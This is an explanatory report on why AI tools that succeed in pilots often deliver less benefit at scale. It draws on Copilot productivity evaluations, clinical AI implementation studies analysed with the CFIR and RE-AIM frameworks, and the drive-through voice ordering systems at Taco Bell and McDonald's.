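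The 26-minute figure came from a survey with 7,115 responses. Users picked a range for the time they saved each day, and the analysts averaged the midpoints. Microsoft later said the savings were equivalent to giving 1,130 civil servants a full year back, and cited them as evidence that AI can deliver "measurable ROI" (return on investment). The 1,130 figure matches a saving of 13 days a year for each of the 20,000 licence holders, assuming 230 working days in a year. That calculation assumes people who did not answer the survey saved as much time as those who did, even though about a fifth of licence holders were not using Copilot in a typical month.

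The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) examined the estimates more closely. Participants kept a diary of how long each task took and how long they guessed it would have taken without Copilot. The evaluators counted the time spent on a task as lost if nobody used the output, or if the participant had done the task only because they had Copilot. This adjustment is somewhat harsh, since a new task can be worth doing, but it changed the results considerably. The average saving on data analysis, for example, fell from 2 hours to 36 minutes.

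The evaluators also watched eleven people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without it. Another analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Saving reported in diaries, after adjustment | Observed minutes, with and without Copilot | Accuracy out of 5, with and without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 0.6 hours | 25.0 and 20.6 | 1.5 and 2.7 |
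| Presentations | None | 10.8 and 18.5 | 1.5 and 5 |
| Summarising research or reports | 0.8 hours | 12.6 and 41.6 | 4 and 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 0.2 hours | 7.5 and 7.7 | 4.3 and 4 |

Copilot users were slower and less accurate at data analysis, although the diary entries showed a time saving. They made slides much faster, but the slides were worse, so measuring time alone would have been misleading. They wrote summaries faster, and the summaries were better. So few people were observed that differences in skill could explain any of these results, and the observed tasks were not identical to those in the diaries, so the evaluators were right to treat the observations as supplementary.

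In the same pilot, 72% of diary respondents were satisfied with Copilot. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive, but they had collected little data on the question. Some participants said they spent the time on more strategic work, and others on training or on a lunchtime walk, which may be good for the employee but does not add to the department's output.

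Adding a comparison group solves only some of these problems. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 colleagues without licences. After adjusting for differences such as job role and enthusiasm for AI, the analysts estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. This is better evidence than a survey of users alone, but staff had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, and every figure still depended on people's own accounts of their work.

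In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* reported that the largest savings were around an hour a day, for some staff, on summaries, first drafts and searches. Staff lost some of that time checking and correcting Copilot's output. Participants had nominated themselves there too.

Software logs avoid the errors of memory but have other limits. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) describes an experiment in which companies gave Copilot licences to randomly chosen staff, and Microsoft's usage data recorded their emails, meetings and documents. On average, 38% of licence holders used Copilot each week. The researchers could not see what anyone wrote, so they could not measure its quality. A companion paper, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), adds that the logs cover only Microsoft's products. An employee who moved meetings from another program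 to Teams would seem to attend more meetings.

None of these studies shows how much more work an organisation got done because of Copilot, or how good that work was. The closest evidence comes from the observed tasks, which involved 11 people.

### When a proxy is good enough

Proxies are often unavoidable because the real outcome is rare, slow or expensive to measure. In the Penda trial, for example, treatment failed too rarely for the researchers to detect a modest improvement. AI also changes faster than researchers can complete most studies. Abaluck and colleagues published their results 16 months after the release of the model version they tested. By the time a company can measure a tool's effect on annual profits, the supplier may no longer sell it.

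In *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, Buyse (2011) suggests that an influential early definition of a valid surrogate may have made researchers too pessimistic about finding one. Buyse also distinguishes between using a biological marker to decide whether to continue developing a drug and using it to replace the clinical outcome. The decisions in an AI pilot differ in a similar way, and a proxy usually needs stronger validation to justify extending the pilot than to justify stopping it.

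A poor result on a proxy measure is enough reason to stop a pilot if the tool cannot help without what the proxy measures. If nurses never see the ward tool's warnings, the team can tell that the current version is failing without counting deaths, though the prediction model may still be worth keeping. Low user satisfaction is a weaker reason to stop, because people can dislike a tool that helps.

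A proxy can also justify stopping a pilot if the direction of its bias is known. If volunteers are likely to exaggerate their savings, and the saving they report is still worth less than the licence costs, the true saving is probably even smaller. This reasoning fails if the proxy could instead understate the saving, as it probably did in METR's later experiment.

Extending a tool because it improved a proxy requires evidence that an improvement of that size leads to a real benefit. Manyara and colleagues describe a heart-failure trial designed to detect a gain of 40 metres in how far patients could walk in six minutes. That threshold was based partly on earlier trials in a different disease, so even this evidence was imperfect. For AI advice in clinics, no one has established how many errors a tool must remove from the records before patients benefit. A pilot that uses a proxy should also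 track harms that the proxy does not measure, such as needless tests or worse slides.

Extending a pilot is easier to justify if the tool is cheap and mistakes are easy to reverse. Suppose a Copilot licence costs £240 a year and an hour of staff time is worth £25. The licence pays for itself if it saves about two and a half minutes per working day, a tenth of the 26 minutes that British civil servants reported. A manager could reasonably argue that even a greatly exaggerated estimate is good enough, but this holds only if the tool saves some time. Developers in METR's 2025 study reported a saving when AI had slowed them down, so dividing their estimates by ten would still have shown a saving.

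The 26 minutes are therefore a good reason to run a larger test, but not to buy licences for everyone. A department with more applicants than licences could allocate the licences at random, give both groups the same work, and compare the time taken and the quality of the results.

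## How the setting decides whether a working tool can be used

On the invented ward, the warnings appeared in a tab that nurses rarely opened. Neither a more accurate model nor greater trust in it would have changed that.

Researchers often sort obstacles like this with the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR), which dates from 2009. *The updated Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research based on user feedback* (Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues, 2022) revised it based on criticism from researchers who had used it. The current version groups 48 individual determinants, called constructs, into five domains. In CFIR, "innovation" means whatever an organisation is introducing.

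| Domain | What it covers | Two constructs, applied to the ward tool |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | The tool itself | *Relative advantage*: warnings arrive before nurses notice the decline themselves. *Adaptability*: the ward can change how high a risk triggers a warning |
| Outer setting | The world outside the hospital | *Policies and laws*: it is clear who is liable if a nurse follows a wrong warning. *Financing*: an insurer or health service helps pay for the tool |
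| Inner setting | The hospital or ward | *Compatibility*: warnings appear on a screen nurses already use. *Relative priority*: managers consider the tool important compared with their other projects |
| Individuals | The people involved and their roles | *Capability*: nurses know what a 30% risk means. *Opportunity*: they have time to re-examine a flagged patient |
| Implementation process | The work of introducing the tool | *Assessing needs*: the project team asks nurses what they would do with a warning. *Reflecting and evaluating*: the team regularly reviews the warnings that nurses missed |

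Researchers usually interview the people who run the project or use the tool, then judge to what extent each construct was present and whether it helped or hindered. They also have to decide where each domain ends. *The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) User Guide* (Reardon, Damschroder and colleagues, 2025) warns that researchers who don't separate the innovation from the work of introducing it cannot tell which of the two failed.

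The framework is hard to use. In the survey by Damschroder and colleagues, 58% of respondents thought it was at least partly more complicated than necessary, and only 16% thought it was easy for people who were not implementation researchers. All the respondents had published a study that mentioned CFIR prominently, so the survey probably missed people who gave up on it because it was too complicated. The revision added more constructs because users had also complained about gaps.

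### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google tried out an eye-screening system in clinics in Thailand in 2018 and 2019. The system examined photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness. It had done about as well as human specialists on stored photographs, but it had problems in the clinics. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics.

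The outer setting favoured the system. Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, and its health ministry wanted to screen 60% of them each year. Nurses already photographed patients' eyes, but a specialist's reading could take up to ten weeks, so the system's ability to give an answer within minutes was a large relative advantage.

The inner setting was less favourable. A good photograph requires a wide pupil and therefore a dark room, and only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. The designers had set the system to reject photographs too poor to assess reliably, and in the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Slow connections caused further delays because the system had to send each image to a remote server. One clinic lost its connection for two hours and screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200.

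Under the original procedure, a rejected photograph led to a referral, even if the nurse could see no sign of disease. The patient then had to travel to a hospital and might lose a day's work, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part in the study. In CFIR's terms, the nurses had the capability to use the system, but they had little time to retake photographs and less motivation once they thought the system might cause their patients unnecessary hardship. Implementation improved when the researchers had a specialist review rejected images before anyone referred the patient.

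The needless referrals would be hard to assign to one domain because they depended on the lighting, the system's quality threshold, the referral rule and the distance to the hospital. A change to any of these would have reduced the number of needless referrals. Changing the rule was probably the cheapest option, since it needed no new rooms or new model.

Researchers using CFIR could easily have missed the patients' side of this. Reardon and colleagues advise against using CFIR to collect data from patients unless they help to introduce the tool, because patients rarely have much influence over whether an organisation uses it. Staff are supposed to report what patients need. The nurses in Thailand did know about the travel problem, but staff who use a tool in a large hospital may never learn what happens to the people they refer.

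*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) later reported the system's accuracy at nine sites in Thailand's national programme. Among 7,651 patients, the system detected 91% of the cases that threatened sight, compared with 85% for retina specialists, and raised about as many false alarms as they did. The model remained accurate outside the laboratory, although the study did not measure whether screening saved anyone's sight. The earlier problems had more to do with getting usable photographs to the model and getting patients to a hospital afterwards than with the model's accuracy.

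### Chest scans in England and Australia

A larger rollout in England ran into delays before most radiologists had seen the software. In 2023, NHS England began a £21 million programme to give AI tools for chest X-rays and CT scans to 66 hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. The tools were meant to highlight abnormalities and help radiologists decide which scans to read first. The trusts bought the tools as 12 regional groups called imaging networks.

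*Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics in NHS services in England* (Ramsay and colleagues, 2025), a study led by University College London, reported that the programme planned to complete contracts by the end of 2023, but contracting took four to ten months longer than expected. In June 2025, about 18 months after the planned date, 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the tools in clinical practice.

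Many of the delays arose in the inner setting. Clinical staff with heavy workloads had little time for the project, and the software had to work with ageing IT systems that differed between hospitals. Staff choosing a supplier had to assess a lot of technical information, and some clinicians were sceptical of AI or did not understand it. Dedicated project managers and networks that shared expertise helped. These delays are not evidence that the tools read scans badly. The evaluation covered only the early stages, so it could not establish whether the tools helped patients once they were running.

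Once radiologists get a tool, their first impressions of it can last. *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (Naicker et al., 2026) draws on 43 interviews at a Brisbane hospital before, during and after it introduced software that marks possible abnormalities on chest CT scans. The researchers organised the interviews with NASSS, a framework for rating complexity, instead of CFIR. Four radiologists had tried the software in 2021 and reported good experiences. When the whole department received it, some staff did not know it had gone live. One consultant compared it to a trainee "with clever ideas, but they're all wrong", and others found that it produced too many images and marked harmless features.

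Naicker and colleagues conclude that this early mistrust persisted even after the software improved. That is plausible, but they also found that problems with accuracy, reliability and speed remained in the year after the launch. Some of the continuing mistrust may therefore have been a fair judgement of the software. Most participants were interviewed only once, so the study could not track how each person's opinion changed.

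### Which determinants recur

Many of the obstacles in these cases also appear in a recent review of reviews. Gilbert, Gacad and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Digital Health Tool Implementation in Clinical Practice Settings*, used CFIR to sort the findings of 22 reviews of AI in clinical care. The most frequently reported determinants include these:

| Determinant | Reviews reporting it as a barrier | Reviews reporting it as a help |
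|---|---|---|
| Users' capability | 15 | 9 |
| Relative advantage | 13 | 14 |
| Design of the tool | 13 | 8 |
| Policies and laws | 13 | 6 |
| Compatibility with existing work | 12 | 9 |
| Access to knowledge and training | 12 | 10 |

More than nine in ten of the roughly 700 underlying studies appeared in only one review, so the agreement among the reviews does not come from counting the same research repeatedly. But the reviews varied in quality, with nine meeting every applicable standard on a checklist and four meeting half or fewer.

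The counts also don't measure importance. A determinant that few reviews mention may have stopped more projects than one that 15 mention. Relative advantage appears about equally often in both columns, presumably because clinicians welcome a tool that saves them time and resent one that doesn't.

Gilbert and colleagues also list determinants they think are missing from CFIR. These include whether clinicians can see how a model reached its answer, whether they trust it, whether it is biased against some groups, who is accountable for its errors, and who maintains it. Another is "existential threat", their term for clinicians' fear that AI will erode their skills or take their jobs.

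Some of these gaps are smaller than they seem. The same review reports unclear liability under "policies and laws", for example, so accountability already has a place in the framework. Fear of losing a job could count as low motivation to use the tool, though recording only "low motivation" would leave out the reason. Maintenance is a more serious omission. A hospital can teach staff a new way of dressing wounds and expect the method to stay the same, but a model may need new data, tests and updates for as long as the hospital uses it.

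### Locked, adaptive and generative tools

Nilsen, Hald and Neher (2026), in *When is AI "just another innovation"?*, argue that how well the framework fits depends on the kind of AI. It suits a locked tool, whose model does not change after launch. A hospital that buys a locked tool for finding lung nodules can specify what it does, who will use it and what evidence supports it, and then look for what helps or hinders its use, much as it would for a new screening procedure.

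Implementation frameworks are often based on the assumption that an innovation is stable and has clear boundaries, so researchers can describe it before launch and distinguish it from its surroundings. The assumption of stability is less reliable for adaptive tools, which developers recalibrate or retrain as new data accumulate. If the ward tool's supplier retrains the model in June, nurses' opinions of it from March may no longer apply.

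Generative tools fit neither assumption well. A chatbot can answer similar questions differently, and if a hospital buys one to summarise notes, staff may start using it to draft letters or suggest diagnoses. The tool would then be in use for tasks that nobody had evaluated and that the hospital had not decided to introduce it for.

Local data make the boundary between the innovation and its setting harder to draw, even for some simpler models. Under CFIR, a hospital's record-keeping would normally belong to the inner setting. But if nurses on one ward enter breathing rates three hours late, a model that relies on those rates will give different warnings there. Nilsen and colleagues therefore propose treating local data as partly a component of the innovation. They make a similar argument about suppliers, which belong to the outer setting but may control the updates that determine how the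 tool behaves.

One recommendation is "lifecycle stewardship", meaning that an organisation keeps testing and governing a tool after launch and is prepared to withdraw it. Even locked tools need this, because their accuracy can drift when patients or records change. Counting how many staff use a tool cannot detect this drift, so the organisation has to monitor accuracy and safety separately.

The argument is persuasive for tools that change during a rollout. At Penda Health, engineers made AI Consult faster and changed what triggered its alerts while clinicians were learning to use it. People interviewed about the tool's "design" in the first week would have described a noticeably different product from people interviewed two months later.

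But the paper by Nilsen and colleagues is a conceptual comparison and does not test whether adaptive or generative tools fail more often or for different reasons. They accept that researchers can place most AI problems somewhere in CFIR, and that staff have always adapted complex programmes to local conditions. A good fit with the framework also does not make a tool easy to introduce. The Brisbane software was an approved product for reading scans, yet the hospital struggled with training, communication and false alarms.

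### Can a list of barriers explain why a project failed?

The main criticism of this research is that a list of barriers drawn from interviews can explain any result afterwards. When a tool fails at a hospital, staff will probably mention a lack of time, training and money. But a hospital where the tool succeeded may have had the same shortages, and its staff can credit good leadership with overcoming them.

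The people who write the studies may also favour some explanations over others. *Real-World Barriers to and Facilitators of Implementing AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) screened 10,875 records published up to May 2022 and found only nine studies that reported determinants from tools in actual use. Together they reported 28 determinants. All six that concerned the implementation process were facilitators, and all four that concerned individuals were barriers. Good planning may have helped and users may have lacked skill or motivation, but we would also expect this pattern if project teams credit their own work and blame the users.

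A better method is to compare places where the same innovation succeeded and failed. Damschroder and Lowery (2013) did this in *Evaluation of a large-scale weight management program*, which studied MOVE!, a programme for American military veterans. They selected five medical centres with very different participation rates, interviewed 24 staff and rated each construct at each centre from −2 (a strong barrier) to +2 (a strong help). They classed two centres as successful, two as unsuccessful and one as in transition.

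Ten of the 31 constructs they assessed strongly distinguished the successful centres from the unsuccessful ones, and two did so weakly. Six of the ten concerned the inner setting: communication, a felt need for change, the programme's priority, goals and feedback, a climate of learning, and leaders' engagement. Three others were relative advantage, attention to patients' needs, and regular reflection on progress. The tenth is unclear because the paper's abstract lists how well staff carried out the plan, but its table has no ratings for that and marks the quality of planning instead.

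The ratings show that interviews at a single site can mislead. One unsuccessful centre had a committed coordinator, an enthusiastic physician and a programme that staff found easy to adapt, all rated +2. If the centre had succeeded, these would have seemed the obvious reasons. Its staff also found the programme very complex, which would have seemed an obvious explanation for the failure, but staff at one of the successful centres also found it very complex.

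Confidence in the evidence did not distinguish the successful centres from the unsuccessful ones either. Three of the five, including one successful and one unsuccessful, had the same mildly positive view of it. If this also holds for AI, a hospital should not expect staff to use a tool just because they are shown a better benchmark score.

With so few centres, some constructs would distinguish the successful ones from the unsuccessful ones by luck. If the ratings were random, both successful centres would outrank both unsuccessful ones on about one construct in six, or roughly five of the 31. In fact 12 constructs distinguished them, which is encouraging, but these are not 12 separate pieces of evidence because the constructs are related. An engaged leader, for example, is also likely to set goals and give the programme priority.

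Hindsight may still have affected the comparison. The interviews took place after the programme had begun, so staff at a struggling centre may have called their leaders disengaged because the programme was struggling. The centre in transition offers limited evidence against this. It had almost no participants in the first year, but its staff gave strong examples of engaged leaders and a need for change, and participation then rose from 0.4 to 7.1 per 1,000 eligible veterans. However, this is only one centre, and it had already restarted the programme by the time of the interviews.

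Other studies have made similar comparisons. *Using the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research to Identify Barriers and Facilitators* (Varsi, Ekstedt and colleagues, 2015) examined a messaging service for patients at a Norwegian hospital. *The implementation of health promotion in primary and community care* compared four health centres, and *Implementation of simulation modelling to improve service planning* compared three sites that used computer models to plan outpatient services.

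| Study | Sites compared | Constructs assessed | Constructs that tracked success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damschroder and Lowery | 2 successful, 2 unsuccessful, 1 in transition | 31 | 12 |
| Varsi and colleagues | 4 successful, 1 unsuccessful | 28 | 12 |
| *The implementation of health promotion* | 1 successful, 2 intermediate, 1 unsuccessful | 18 | 11 |
| *Implementation of simulation modelling* | 2 successful, 1 mixed | 6 | 4 |

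In each study, a substantial share of constructs were not associated with success, so the method can rule out some explanations. But some of the comparisons depend on very few sites. Varsi and colleagues had only one unsuccessful unit, so anything unusual about that unit could look like a cause of failure. They also defined success by how many eligible patients staff told about the service, though only 22% of the patients who joined the study ever sent a message.

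The studies agree less about which constructs matter. Varsi and colleagues compared their results with those of two earlier studies and found that 24 constructs distinguished sites in at least one of the three studies, but only two, attention to patients' needs and the availability of resources, did so in all three. Neither is a safe general rule, because patients' needs did not track success in the health-promotion study, and all three sites in the simulation study lacked resources, including the two that succeeded.

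How often the AI literature mentions a factor is no better a guide to whether it matters. None of the 22 reviews that Gilbert and colleagues examined reported communication or relative priority as a determinant, although both strongly distinguished the centres in the weight-management study. Communication was a prominent problem in Brisbane, so the reviews probably missed it or described it under another heading, though AI tools may differ from weight-loss classes in this respect.

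None of the four comparisons involved a clinical AI tool. England's chest-imaging programme would suit such a comparison, because 43 trusts were using the tools in June 2025 and 23 were not. With that many sites, researchers could measure how strongly each construct was associated with use, as a study of telephone coaching for American veterans did. According to Reardon and colleagues, that study found that successful implementation correlated at about 0.65 with both capable project leaders and effective efforts to engage staff. In a similar English study, the people rating each trust should not know whether it was using the tools, and ideally they would work from interviews recorded before the launch.

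## Why benefits shrink from pilot to rollout and over time

A tool can be as good after a rollout as in the pilot and still bring much less benefit. Some hospitals never switch it on, others use it for only some patients, and staff who had no part in the pilot may ignore more of its advice.

### RE-AIM and the arithmetic of a rollout

Evaluators can track these losses with RE-AIM, a framework that *Evaluating the public health impact of health promotion interventions* (1999) proposed for public health programmes. The E originally stood for efficacy, but it stands for effectiveness in the version that Glasgow, Harden and colleagues (2019) describe in *RE-AIM Planning and Evaluation Framework*. The examples in the table describe a fictional hospital group that has bought a tool to check prescriptions for errors.

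| Dimension | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The share of the intended people who take part, and how typical they are | The tool checks 60% of prescriptions at the hospitals that use it |
| Effectiveness | The effect on important outcomes, including harms | Errors fall by 20% when staff follow the tool's advice |
| Adoption | The share of sites and staff who start using it, and how typical they are | Half of the hospitals switch it on |
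| Implementation | Whether staff use it consistently and as intended, what they change, and what it costs | Staff follow 70% of the advice |
| Maintenance | Whether the use and the effect last | Unknown until later |

The tool prevents 4.2% of the group's prescribing errors, because 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.042. In a pilot on one ward with keen staff, the tool might have covered 95% of prescriptions and staff might have followed 90% of its advice. It would then have prevented about 17% of the ward's errors (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.2). The rollout brings about a quarter of that benefit, although the tool's effect on each prescription hasn't changed.

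A manager can also use the calculation to decide what to improve. A model that cut errors by 30% instead of 20% would raise the total to 6.3%, while persuading the remaining hospitals to switch on the existing tool would raise it to 8.4%.

This multiplication assumes that errors are evenly spread. If the adopting hospitals are the best-run half of the group and account for only 30% of its errors, the tool prevents 2.5% of errors instead of 4.2%. If they account for 70%, it prevents 5.9%. The 20% effect must also stay the same when staff follow less of the advice. Busy staff may follow only the advice they nearly agreed with already, and each piece of advice they followed would then prevent fewer errors. The calculation leaves out any effect on other prescriptions, though ignored alerts could distract staff, and a doctor could apply the lesson of one alert elsewhere. The 20% also has to come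 from routine use, because a figure from a closely supervised trial would make the total too high.

Glasgow, Klesges and colleagues proposed multiplying RE-AIM scores in *Evaluating the impact of health promotion programs* (2006), but admitted that nobody can prove this is better than adding or averaging them. Multiplication follows from the definitions when the outcome is a simple count of prevented errors. Multiplying their scores is more debatable because they also deduct points when a programme attracts or helps some groups more than others.

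Glasgow, Klesges and colleagues compare two invented programmes to help people stop smoking. A telephone service reaches many smokers and has a small effect, while an intensive group course reaches few and has a large one. After a deduction for helping some groups more than others, the course scores 0.078 and the telephone service 0.03. Without that deduction, the telephone service would score about 0.14 and the course about 0.08. The researchers expect a health department to choose the telephone service despite its lower score, because far more organisations could offer it.

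Glasgow, Harden and colleagues say that evaluators often confuse reach with adoption, and report adoption and maintenance much less often than the other dimensions. The confusion matters for AI because suppliers like to announce how many organisations have their product, but a tool that 200 hospitals have adopted may still reach very few of their patients.

### What makes a pilot flattering

The example assumed that the tool had the same effect in the pilot and the rollout. In practice, the conditions of a pilot can inflate that effect as well as the share of advice that staff follow:

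- Volunteer users are often keener on the tool and more adaptable than their colleagues.
- Expert staff are on hand to answer questions and fix faults.
- The organisers choose sites with supportive managers and reliable equipment.
- The pilot is short, so it ends before enthusiasm fades or trained staff leave.
- The data are selected, so the tool gets cleaner and more complete inputs than it will in everyday work.

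ICMI's *Why Your AI Pilot Succeeded, But Your Rollout Failed*, an opinion piece about call centres, describes most of these conditions but offers no data on their effects. An executive quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Works—Until It Doesn’t* gives an example of selected data. A customer-support feature did very well in offline tests, but its quality dropped within days of launch. Real customers mixed languages, pasted in incomplete questions and attached screenshots.

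The best measurements come from health programmes. Beets, Weaver and colleagues (2020), in *Identification and evaluation of risk of generalizability biases*, found 39 programmes related to childhood obesity that had been tested in a pilot and again in a larger trial. They recorded which pilots had features that would be hard to keep at scale, and compared each programme's effects in the pilot and the larger trial.

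| Feature of the pilot | Programmes with the feature | Change in effect size when the larger trial dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| More expert people delivered the programme | 19 | −0.33 |
| The programme was shorter | 15 | −0.34 |
| The people delivering it had more support | 13 | −0.35 |
| Researchers used less reliable measurements | 4 | −0.36 |
| Participants were not typical of the target group | 3 | −0.07, which could be chance |

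Effect size here is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If the standard deviation of children's daily exercise is 20 minutes, a drop of 0.35 means the programme added seven fewer minutes a day in the larger trial than in the pilot. That loss is serious because many such programmes add only a few minutes.

Experts delivered 19 of the programmes in the pilot, and eight of those in the larger trial too. The effect hardly changed in those eight (−0.02), which suggests that losing the experts was part of the problem. The evidence on untypical participants is much weaker, because it comes from only three programmes. Beets and colleagues could not test the effect of choosing favourable sites, because none of the 39 pilots took place in an unusually favourable setting by their definition. Even among pilots with funding from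 large public bodies, over half relied on unusually expert staff or ran for a shorter time.

These features explain only part of the loss. von Klinggraeff, Pfledderer and colleagues (2024), in *Are the Risk of Generalizability Biases Generalizable?*, repeated the analysis with 47 programmes on smoking, drinking, violence and sexually transmitted infections. The effect size fell by an average of 0.38 when a pilot had one of the features and the larger trial did not, but it also fell by 0.24 when neither had it. So most of the decline would probably have happened even if the pilots had lacked these features.

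One likely reason is that researchers tend to run a larger trial only after an encouraging pilot, and some encouraging pilots were lucky.

None of this research involved AI, and the comparison is imperfect. A class teacher who takes over from a specialist may teach a lesson badly, whereas a model produces the same output whoever runs it. Support for users is a closer parallel, because AI pilots often include training and technical help that would be too expensive to give everyone in a rollout. Penda's clinicians, for example, had individual coaching.

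### False positives and effects that do not transfer

The economist John List calls the loss of effect at scale a "voltage drop", after the way voltage falls along a cable. In *Will It Scale?* (Issues in Science and Technology), Omar Al-Ubaydli and List give five causes. One is a false positive, where the programme never worked and the pilot's result was a fluke. In the other four, the programme worked in the pilot, but either the effect depended on conditions that changed or the costs rose.

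Their example of a false positive is D.A.R.E., an American programme that taught schoolchildren to refuse drugs. A study of about 1,800 children in Honolulu found that it worked, and the government expanded it across the country. Later studies found that it did not work. List told the podcast Big Brains that nobody had tried to repeat the Honolulu result before the expansion.

False positives can be common even when every pilot is run honestly. Suppose companies pilot 100 AI tools, of which 20 work. The pilots are small, so they detect only half of the tools that work, and each useless tool has a 5% chance of passing by luck. Ten useful tools and four useless ones pass, so more than a quarter of the successful pilots are false positives.

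Luck also exaggerates the effects of tools that do work. Suppose a tool really cuts errors by 10%, and pilots are so small that only a measured cut of about 10% or more counts as statistically significant. About half of the pilots will fail by chance, and the rest will show an average cut of about 14%. When companies roll out the tools that passed, the average benefit will fall from about 14% to 10%, even if nothing about the tool, the staff or the patients has changed.

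List's other four causes involve a real difference between the pilot and the rollout:

- **Unrepresentative people.** The first households to join an energy-saving scheme are often those most interested in saving energy.
- **Unrepresentative conditions.** Engineers tested a smart thermostat on its best settings, but most customers changed them, and the expected savings never appeared.
- **Spillovers.** Uber found that drivers who could receive tips through its app earned more and worked more. When it extended tipping to every driver, so many were on the road that they spent more time with empty cars, and the gain disappeared.
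- **Rising costs.** A preschool programme can hire 30 good teachers at the normal wage, but a programme that needs 30,000 would have to pay more or accept worse ones.

The thermostat also failed in implementation, because customers did not use it as the engineers intended. Spillovers could affect hospital AI too. Suppose a tool on one ward recommends 10 extra scans a day and the scanner has room for 12, so the pilot goes well. When five wards have the tool, the 50 extra scans create a queue, and patients on wards without the tool also wait longer.

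Repeating the pilot helps separate false positives from the other causes. If the benefit disappears at a second site with similar staff, patients and support, the original result was probably luck. If the benefit appears again there but not in ordinary hospitals, the effect is real and depends on something they lack.

Al-Ubaydli and List recommend building the likely constraints into the first study. For a preschool near Chicago, List's team recruited teachers the way the local district would have, instead of choosing the best available. An AI pilot could do the same by including reluctant staff and a site with old computers. This costs more, and a poor result would be harder to interpret, because a tool that fails under difficult conditions might have worked under good ones.

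The list of causes is useful for planning a pilot, but the evidence for it is uneven. In *John List's The Voltage Effect*, Collins objects that List argues from experience about why ideas fail to scale, even though he built his career on testing such claims with experiments. Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind themselves asked other researchers to measure how much each cause matters in practice. The examples show that each cause can occur, but not which is most common.

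### Automated ordering at drive-through restaurants

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East presents Taco Bell's AI voice system for drive-through orders as a successful pilot that failed on expansion. The chain's parent company, Yum! Brands, tested the system for two years at more than 100 restaurants in 13 states. In 2024 an executive said the company was confident in the system's effectiveness, and it spread to more than 500 restaurants.

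Customers then posted its mistakes online. When one ordered a large Mountain Dew, the system asked what they would like to drink with it. Another ordered 18,000 cups of water. According to the magazine, Taco Bell rolled the system back in 2025 after two million orders.

Taco Bell may have paused or changed its voice AI in 2025, but any rollback didn't last, so the system is now a poor example of a withdrawn AI project. Revell (2026), in *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*, reported in July that it was running at more than 890 restaurants in 38 states. Omilia (2026), the supplier, announced an agreement to continue the deployment. In October the number was still above 890, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026).

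The restaurant case doesn't clearly show a loss of effect at scale either. Showing that would require measuring accuracy the same way at the test restaurants and the later ones, and the magazine's account has only a statement of confidence from the company about the test and a few embarrassing clips from the rollout. The magazine attributes the errors to accents, fast speech and engine noise, which are plausible causes but were also present at the original restaurants.

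A simpler possibility is that rare mistakes became visible because the system took more orders. Suppose it makes an absurd mistake once per 100,000 orders. A pilot of 20,000 orders would have about an 82% chance of containing none. Two million orders would produce about 20, and a clip of just one is enough for national publicity. The system would have performed as well as it did in the pilot, but customers and managers would have had good reason to think it had got worse. Publicity may also have changed customers' behaviour, since someone who asks for 18,000 cups of water is presumably trying to break the system.

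The evidence of success is no better. *Yum! Brands executive pushes back against AI hate* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported an executive's claim that the system had helped Taco Bell keep its staff by making their jobs easier. That would be a benefit, because taking orders over a headset during a rush is hard work. But restaurants with the system may differ from those without it in management, pay or location. Staff retention is also a poor measure of whether customers get the right food.

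Tech Times UK's *McDonald's Gives AI Another Shot* (2026) reports that McDonald's ended its first attempt at automated ordering, a partnership with IBM, over accuracy problems but is now testing another assistant, called Archy.

ABC News' *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026) reported in June that the company was testing ArchIQ, the wider system that includes Archy. By September, McDonald's had decided to extend it and planned to start the American rollout in 2027. According to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026), McDonald's says Archy is more than 90% accurate and expects it to free at least 50 hours of staff time per restaurant each week.

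Whether 90% accuracy is good depends on what McDonald's counted. If nine in ten orders are completely correct, a restaurant that serves 500 cars a day gets 50 orders wrong. If nine in ten items are correct and a typical order has four items, only about 66% of orders are completely correct, assuming the errors are independent. Staff may catch many of these mistakes before the customer drives away, but catching them takes some of the time the system is supposed to save.

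McDonald's also expects each American restaurant to gain roughly $100,000 a year in cash flow, but that figure combines gains from ArchIQ with savings on supplies and marketing. Even if restaurants reach it, the company won't be able to tell from the total how much ArchIQ contributed. It could find out by making the other changes everywhere at once, starting ArchIQ at randomly chosen restaurants, and measuring complete orders, waiting times and staff hours at every restaurant.

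### What changes after launch

A rollout that begins well may still lose some of its benefit over time. In the invented hospital group, the tool prevented 4.2% of prescribing errors. If a third of the adopting hospitals stop using it, the figure falls to 2.8%.

Drift is a change in a tool's performance after launch, caused by changes in the data, the setting or the model. For example, a model trained mostly on middle-aged patients may do worse when a hospital opens a ward for the elderly. A company's chatbot may do worse when customers start to ask about a new product that it has no information on.

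Staff can change how they record data even when the patients stay the same. Suppose nurses on the invented ward used to check breathing rates every hour only for patients they were worried about, and the model learned to associate hourly readings with danger. If the hospital then introduces hourly checks for everyone, the model will give false warnings about healthy patients. A manager looking at data quality would see only an improvement, because the readings are more complete than before.

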